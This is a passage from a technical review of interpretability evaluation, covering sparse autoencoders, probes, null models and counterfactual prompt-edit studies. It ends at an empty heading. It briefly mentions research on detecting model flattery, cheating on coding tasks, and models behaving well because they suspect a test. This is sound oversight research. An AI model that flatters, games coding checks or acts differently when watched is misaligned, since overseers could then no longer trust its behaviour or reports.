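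The two rules disagree about strings such as )(, which has equal numbers of both brackets but does not nest. Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 strings like this. Some networks accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected most of them. A few one-layer networks instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, although they never used this rule on familiar strings.

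The researchers wanted to predict these differences using only the networks' internal behavior on familiar strings. They looked for attention heads that track depth, which in this task is negative wherever more brackets have closed than opened. A head qualified if its attention cleanly separated negative depths from nonnegative ones in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Networks with at least one such head were much more likely to follow the nesting rule on the unseen strings.

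The pattern persisted among networks with the same number of layers and the same weight decay, so these settings did not fully explain it, though they also affected which rule a network learned. For every combination of settings that produced mixed outcomes, the median network without a depth-tracking head rejected no more of the unseen strings than the bottom quarter of networks with one.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks used these patterns by making every head spread its attention evenly. This hurt networks whose heads consistently favored negative depths, but it improved adherence to the nesting rule in networks with a more common type of head, which favors whichever sign of depth the string ends on. That attention pattern indicated that the network had learned the nesting rule, even though it made the network worse at applying the rule. Because the test changed all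 the heads at once, it cannot isolate the effect of any single one.

On familiar strings, the same intervention reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.5%, and its effects on familiar and unseen strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings could have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, so interventions need held-out tests as much as PCA does.

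This evidence is encouraging, but the method would be hard to apply to a large language model. Li and colleagues had hundreds of comparable networks and knew both candidate rules in advance, so they knew what kind of head to look for. Someone studying a single commercial model usually has neither advantage.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied a single model, Llama 3 8B. Using features that the model does rely on, they predicted well which of its answers would be correct after the prompts changed. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The researchers located the internal variables that carry the relevant comparisons. For each new prompt, they copied such a variable into the model's processing of other prompts that it had answered correctly, and checked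 whether the output changed as the mechanism predicts.

The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On familiar prompts, a simple classifier trained on the vector at the prompt's last token scored 0.955, and the copying method scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, such as from dollars to lira, the classifier fell to 0.627, while the copying method fell only to 0.856. The copying method was best in eight of ten such tests. Its advantage was smaller on general exam questions, where the researchers knew little about the mechanism.

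Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features are the more robust predictors. This need not conflict with the unused attention patterns in the bracket networks, because the two studies tested different predictions. The unused patterns can reveal which rule a network learned because they are a by-product of learning it. Huang and colleagues predicted whether a particular answer was right, which depends more on whether the mechanism worked on that input.

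### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

For most behavior of large language models, nobody knows the mechanism or the candidate rules. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations by whether they help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were slightly different. Their system, CHIVE, collects examples in four steps:

- It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 responses to each.
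- A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior.
- An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
- A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min", as returning numbers from 2 to 9 for certain inputs, when the true range was 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to one of 30, so the names had apparently caused the error.

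Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Even the false claims were hypotheses that the investigating agent chose to test. The scoring uses only the measured outcomes because the explanations themselves may be partly wrong.

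A language model then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also call a tool up to five times to read the target model's activations, the internal vectors that model computes as it runs. One tool was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Another was a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations in words. The third was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector into a small number of features, each with a written label. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

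| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. Varying the number of tool calls or token positions changed Opus's score by −0.012 to +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. A second target model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result.

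The tools changed the predictions but did not improve them overall. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a causal link were common but added almost nothing to what the transcript already showed.

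In one failure, Gemma looked up the Twitch streamer "xqc" although the user had named nobody. It had copied the name from a default setting in the prompt. The autoencoder described Gemma as generating names of famous streamers, which led Opus to predict that changing the default would make no difference. With only the transcript, Opus had favored the correct prediction.

The test favored the transcript over the tools in two ways. The tools could only read activations, because changing activations would come close to running the experiment itself. The behaviors also had causes that someone could find by editing the prompt. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study, notes that Anthropic often uses such tools on harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Realistic edits are difficult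 to construct in those cases, so the tools might help more there. But it also recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, which seems right given that the tools failed where checking was easy.

Training worked better than the tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 claims, respectively, about their own behavior. They tested the models on whole investigations held out from training (a grouped split) and on conversations from an automated auditing tool that had supplied no training data. Both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus on every test set.

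A harder test used prompts that hint at an answer, which the researchers had not targeted in training. The model had to predict whether removing the hint would change its response. In one version, the user gives an opinion on a moral dispute, and in the other, the prompt suggests an answer to an exam question. The error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report imply these accuracies, where guessing would score 50%:

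| Model and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, moral disputes | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, moral disputes | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam questions | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The gains carry over to every test, but their size varies widely. The larger model still answered "yes" far too rarely after training, so its accuracy understates how well it ranked the cases.

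Training improved predictions of a model's behavior even without access to its internal workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about one of the two, and the other predicted that model's behavior as well as the model itself did. The training seems to have taught both models regularities that can be learned from examples alone.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later found an advantage from inside access on a different task. The study trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role, partly using data from the CHIVE method. On five held-out tests for problems such as flattery and cheating on coding tasks, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcripts and 0.796 for activation oracles. Two other models trained on the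 observer's data scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper presents as evidence that sharing the model's weights helps. But both did worse than the outside model, which had no such training, so part of the gap may come from how poorly they learned the task.

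## Sparse autoencoders and the variance they explain

PCA describes a network's activations with fewer directions than they have coordinates. A sparse autoencoder instead learns many more directions than coordinates but uses only a few of them for each activation vector. This design is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and activating only a few at a time. If the hypothesis is right and the autoencoder finds those directions, researchers can label each one with a concept and study it separately.

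The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a long list of nonnegative numbers called latents, z₁ to zₘ, most of which are zero. The second half, the decoder, has a direction d for each latent and reconstructs the vector as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where b is a learned constant vector. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

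The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, and λ sets how heavily.

Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so some inputs get more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka arranges the latents in nested groups.

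### Two formulas for explained variance

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder's reconstructions by explained variance, which is R² with squared distances between vectors:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation vector. Some widely used software instead computed the ratio of squared error to squared distance from the mean for each token, then averaged the ratios.

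The pooled and averaged formulas can give very different results. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.9. The pooled formula gives 1 − 10.9/101, or 89%. The averaged formula takes the mean of the two error ratios, 0.1 and 0.9, and gives 1 − 0.5, or 50%. The chart of psychology experiments that Simmons examined had a similar problem.

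Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, encountered this problem when comparing autoencoders with clustering on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The clustering figures came from the pooled formula, while the autoencoder figures came from the averaged one. The clustering method replaced each activation with the nearest of 4,096 or 16,384 cluster centers, which is like having a single active latent. Under these mismatched formulas, it seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only autoencoders with more than 100 active latents matched it.

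When the pooled formula was used for both methods and a smaller mistake was corrected, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, while autoencoders often explained more than 90%. A combination of PCA and clustering, which had appeared to beat most of the autoencoders, performed about as well as the basic ones. Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against autoencoders. Either formula is adequate for comparing autoencoders with each other, since the two formulas gave roughly proportional results within a layer, but mixing the formulas reversed the conclusion.

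### Autoencoders tested on 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot check whether an autoencoder with high explained variance has found them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the data.

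When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent's direction (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

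They then made some features far more common than others, as in real networks. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

These percentages count every feature equally, which makes the second result look worse than it is. Feature frequencies ranged from about one in 16 activations to one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of features therefore account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder that finds only common features could still describe most of a typical activation, but it would be much less useful for finding a rare feature, such as one connected with a dangerous behavior.

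The experiment also assumed that features occur independently. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. With the number of active latents set to 20, its explained variance was 0.897 and the average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.644. The figures were 0.844 and 0.441 for JumpReLU, 0.799 and 0.322 for BatchTopK, and 0.773 and 0.309 for Matryoshka. Korznikov and colleagues cite these results as confirmation that high explained variance can accompany poor recovery. The results do show this, but the four designs rank in the same order on both measures.

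### Why held-out activations don't expose wrong parts

An autoencoder can reconstruct well with the wrong directions without having overfitted. Those that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, have about 340 million weights each. They learned from 500 million tokens with 2,304 coordinates each, or more than 3,000 numbers per weight. With so much data, explained variance should be about the same on new text from the same source as on the training text.

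A sparse autoencoder can explain all the variance in a network's activations and still learn the wrong features. For example, suppose a network has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the first is at least as active as the second in all the available text. An autoencoder that learns the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) instead reconstructs the activation (3, 1) exactly, as 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1), and does the same for any new activation that meets this condition. Explained variance is 100% both in-sample and held-out, although one latent mixes the two features and the other understates how active the first feature is.

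This is non-identifiability, as with the separate terms of a scaling law. Held-out variance tests only the sum of the parts. A distribution shift could reveal the mistake in this example because latents cannot be negative. If the second feature became the stronger one, as in (1, 3), the autoencoder could get no closer than (2, 2).

A large dictionary of directions also makes reconstruction easier. In 100 dimensions, any 20 directions with freely chosen coefficients capture about 20% of the variance of random vectors. An encoder that picks a good 20 out of 3,200 for each vector can capture much more. Freedman's screening of noise predictors also gained from selection, but the gain disappeared on new cases because the selected predictors stayed the same. An encoder selects again for every new activation, so its advantage carries over to held-out data. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that something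 like this happens in real models, but they have not confirmed it.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

To find out how much of an autoencoder's performance depends on learned parts, Korznikov and colleagues built three null models:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns when to activate them.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
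- The frozen encoder has random weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Besides explained variance, they used three tests that researchers often take as evidence of meaningful latents. For interpretability, a language model described a latent based on the text that activated it most, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. For probing, they picked the latent that best separated examples of a concept from other examples and measured how accurately it classified new ones. For editing, they tested whether altering latents could make the model change one fact but keep another, such as placing Paris in Japan while still reporting that Parisians speak French.

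The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, from layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama.

| Autoencoder | Variance, Gemma | Variance, Llama | Probing, Gemma | Probing, Llama | Editing, Gemma | Editing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.805 | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.699 | 0.659 | 0.752 | 0.728 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.426 | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.554 | 0.491 |
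| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.424 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.641 | 0.492 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 for interpretability on Gemma, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the null models match trained autoencoders on these tests, and that good scores therefore do not prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

Saying that the null models "match" the trained autoencoders overstates the results. The trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs. They also did significantly better in 21 of the 30 probing comparisons and 20 of the 30 editing comparisons, even with only three random seeds each. The headline figures compare the trained autoencoder with whichever null model did best on each test, but no single null model in the table comes close on every test.

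The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a new, learned direction. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner null model for reconstruction, and its explained variance is much lower. Probing and interpretability tests depend on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the relevant null model for them. Its probing accuracy on Gemma was 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

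The editing scores on Llama are nearly uninformative. Each score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. One JumpReLU null model failed completely on Llama, with zero explained variance and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version.

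Even so, the null models show that much of each score requires little learning. Random directions alone gave an explained variance of 0.57 on Gemma, so a trained autoencoder's 0.85 should be compared with that figure instead of zero. TopK's success on artificial data did not carry over either, since its null models were about as competitive on real activations as those of the other designs. (A different kind of null model gives the language model itself random weights, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports similar scores for those networks in many settings.)

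### Whether another training run finds the same latents

If an autoencoder finds a network's true features, a second one trained on the same network should find them too. Researchers can measure this reproducibility without knowing what the true features are.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used each selected activation only once, so good performance could not come from memorizing repeated data. They paired each autoencoder's latents one to one with the reference's and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the same partner.

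| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, standard design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the language model's predictive ability survives when reconstructions replace its activations, on a scale where 0 means replacing the activations with zeros and 1 means no loss. One BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.979 after 5 million tokens and 0.987 after 500 million. This score alone gave little reason to train beyond 5 million tokens, even though almost none of the latents had settled by then.

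Agreement was much higher under a looser criterion, which required only that a latent's encoder and decoder weights point to the same partner in the other autoencoder, however weak the similarity. At 5 million tokens, 66.6% of the BatchTopK latents met it. But this may partly reflect a shared starting point, so agreement between independent runs could be lower. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the partners have the same index number in both autoencoders, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. One of these two pairs has an average similarity below 0.2.

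*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds. In runs with limited computing power, reconstruction appeared to have converged, but the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries. Longer training made the decoders more similar.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer more encouraging evidence. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn each text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

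These matches required only similar decoder directions, a weaker condition than Ghosh and colleagues', which partly explains the higher figures. Peng and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, larger autoencoders recover a growing set of features, starting with the most common. This agrees with Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data, where the features that autoencoders found were the common ones.

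Reproducible latents can still be mixtures, since combining features that often occur together may be efficient for both autoencoders being compared. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in one of the smaller autoencoders that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers robots. The largest autoencoder has separate latents for these.

### Held-out tests of individual latents

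Another way to test the parts is to use them on tasks with known answers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained some classifiers on the latents of autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B and others directly on the model's activations. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and scored it on a separate test set.

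The researchers used validation data to select a classifter for each task. They selected an autoencoder classifier in 14 of the 113 tasks, but having that option slightly lowered average test performance. It also brought no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce or one class was rare. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, the autoencoder classifier did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

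Logistic regression also generally did better in eight further tests that changed the kind of prompt. In one, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, a drop that random splits of English text would not have revealed. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it had tracked the English words rather than the concept.

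Weak baselines can make autoencoders look better. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder classifier use every token in the prompt and the baseline only the last, the autoencoder outperformed the baseline 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use every token. They also compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no significant improvement in probing. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, notes that newer designs reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

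Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that simple linear classifiers detected harmful intent better than autoencoders did, and they became less enthusiastic about autoencoder research. *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, replies that such tests may underestimate autoencoders because they mostly use clean labels and little distribution shift. That is a reasonable concern about the field in general, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested both noisy labels and shifted prompts.

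### Autoencoders as a source of hypotheses

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend autoencoders in a position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that the negative results concern known concepts, for which a researcher can train a classifier or write a prompt. They consider autoencoders more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, such as when studying what makes people click on a headline.

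Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels of an established grammar data set. Many of those labels turned out to be doubtful, and in a sample, about 25% differed from the majority vote of three language models. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but the latent matched the vote much more often on sentences where the vote differed from the label.

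This defense is persuasive because it relies on a weaker claim about the decomposition. A latent that leads researchers to hypothesize that questions attract clicks is useful if the pattern holds for new headlines, whether or not the latent corresponds to a real feature of the network. The held-out data then test the hypothesis, and passing that test would not support the stronger claim that the network uses that latent to compute its answers.

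### Decomposing weights instead of activations

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Goodfire, 2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey try to test the parts more directly. Their method splits a network's weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents. For each token, a second network estimates which subcomponents are necessary. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is partly or fully removed, including combinations chosen to change the output most.

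This requirement is much stricter than accurate reconstruction. The subcomponents plus a small remainder add up to the original network's weights, so reproducing the output with everything switched on is only weak evidence that the subcomponents are correct. If two wrong subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at each token. The original model's loss on validation text was 2.71. With all subcomponents active but without the remainder, the loss was 2.72. Partially removing the unnecessary ones at random raised it to 2.84, about the loss the original model had reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the subcomponents with a nonzero importance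 estimate raised it to 2.94, equivalent to about 12% of training.

In the harder, worst-case test, Braun and colleagues searched for damaging removals and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original's, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so the decomposition fails under a long enough search. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but do not say how much is enough.

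Braun and colleagues also compared their weight decomposition with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a layer's computation. With standard training for each method, the weight decomposition achieved a lower loss for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on matching objectives, although the transcoders overfitted more to whichever objective they were trained on. The weight decomposition's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders. When Braun and colleagues allowed up to eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas larger transcoders split their latents into narrower ones. The stable number is encouraging, but it does not establish that another run would find the same subcomponents.

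## Explanations found in networks with random weights

In a 2009 study, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person felt. They then looked for voxels (small cubes of scanned tissue) where the signal differed between photographs and rest. With a threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel, they found a cluster of 81 cubic millimeters in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

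A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 of them would pass that threshold by chance if the scan contained only noise. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even with an error rate of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05. Every major analysis package offered such corrections, but researchers often skipped them. Of 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, 67 reported uncorrected results, and at one conference poster session, 33 of 42 did.

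The dead salmon was a null model, a comparison system known to lack the structure being tested for. A second scan would probably also have exposed the false positives, because noise rarely produces apparent activity in the same voxels twice. Bennett and colleagues accept a looser threshold for selecting a brain region if the researcher then tests that region on independent data.

### A language model that has learned nothing

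*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through the network and averaged each review's token vectors at every layer. Some principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. As with the salmon, the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they do not expect the correlations to survive such a correction.

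They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's internal vectors. Under cross-validation, the probe predicted the sentiment of reviews it had not seen with better-than-chance accuracy, so testing on held-out data does not reveal a mistake here.

Suppose the random weights give the word "superb" the vector (0.3, −1.2) and the word "dull" the vector (−0.9, 0.4). A probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives "superb" a score of 1.5 and "dull" a score of −1.3. The average of a review's word vectors still reflects which words it contains, so the probe will tend to be right about new reviews that use the same words. The network only gave each word a distinct vector, and the probe learned from the labels which vectors go with praise.

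Adding more random layers does not necessarily erase this information. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different internal vectors. The vectors therefore still identify the input, though a simple probe may not recover all the information in them.

The cross-validated accuracy supports the claim that a probe can read sentiment from BERT's vectors, but not the claim that BERT computes sentiment, which is false when the network's weights are random.

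### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also score well by memorizing. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To check a probe that labels parts of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might be an adjective everywhere it appears, and trains the same kind of probe on this control task. The network cannot have learned the random labels, so any success should be due to the probe. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

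The design of the control task matters a lot. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy for the control task is pure memorization. Selectivity can also conflict with other evidence about a probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion.

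A control is more informative if it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 50 probes to predict whether inserting a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning would let the model recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

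Shuffled labels would not have exposed the problem with the random BERT. A probe trained on shuffled sentiment labels should get about half of new reviews right, so the probe trained on real labels would still look selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets high selectivity as evidence that a representation encodes the property. This is fair even here, because the random vectors encode the words that reveal sentiment. Finding out what the network itself has added requires a different comparison.

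### Comparing a network with randomized copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on many copies with random weights. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies, it is about 0.01.

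The researchers ran this test on three probing tasks, using 100 randomized copies for each. In the first, a probe predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews from a trained BERT. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the copies, by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline.

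The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160M. Other researchers had treated success on such tasks as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. This time, the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before processing them. The embeddings alone gave a cross-validated R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers outperformed the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, which is still very strong evidence that they add spatial information. But most of the spatial information the probe recovered was already in the embeddings.

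Failing to distinguish BERT from its random copies on sentiment does not prove that BERT adds nothing, since 1,000 reviews may have been too few to detect a modest difference. BERT's advantage over the copies also grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, the paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is available from the tokens and survives a pass through random layers.

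Some findings pass this kind of test easily. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the raw coordinates of three language models. In versions of the models with random weights, the same procedure found 0, 0 and 11 of the 175. Average detection scores, for which chance is 0.5, were 0.60 to 0.68 in the random models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input tokens that survive random processing, as in the film reviews. It used only one random version of each model, so the formula above could not give a p-value below 0.5, but the gap between the random and trained models is large.

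### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

- Estimation error is variation due to limited data, random seeds or analysis settings. It includes missing corrections for multiple tests, as with the salmon.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
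- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the uncertain terms of a scaling law.
- A mismatch between quantity and claim occurs when researchers measure one thing and report another, such as measuring whether a probe can read sentiment and reporting that the network computes it.

The random BERT example has two problems: its uncorrected correlations contain estimation error, and the quantity its probe measures does not match the claim drawn from it. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and randomized networks can expose many mismatches of the second kind. The paper considers non-identifiability the deeper problem, because more data does not solve it and it affects methods that intervene on a network as well as those that only read from it.

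### Flexible maps between algorithms and networks

Interventions seem to offer stronger evidence than probes because they test whether a network uses the information it contains. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for where a network stores the algorithm's intermediate variables, and tests those locations by copying the values there from one run into another, as Huang and colleagues did. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network's output then matches the algorithm's prediction.

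A variable may be spread across many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's vector in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates between runs, convert the result back and run the rest of the network. The map is usually linear, typically a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves that task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs produce different vectors at every layer, that some vector at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.

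The result holds because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Each vector identifies the input that produced it, so the map can place any information about that input in the coordinates to be swapped. A swap that changes the variable creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. The map can convert this combination back into any vector, including one that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts, so the perfect score reflects the map's flexibility.

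Sutter and colleagues also tested how well such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a small network receives four vectors and reports whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, accuracy for two candidate algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence about where in the network the computation happens. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

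The language-model task used sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", which the model should complete with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. When the weights were random, a nonlinear map gave near-perfect accuracy at every model size. The largest model begins to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training, including before the first step. The accuracy of the linear map followed the model's progress much more closely.

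### When held-out inputs expose the map

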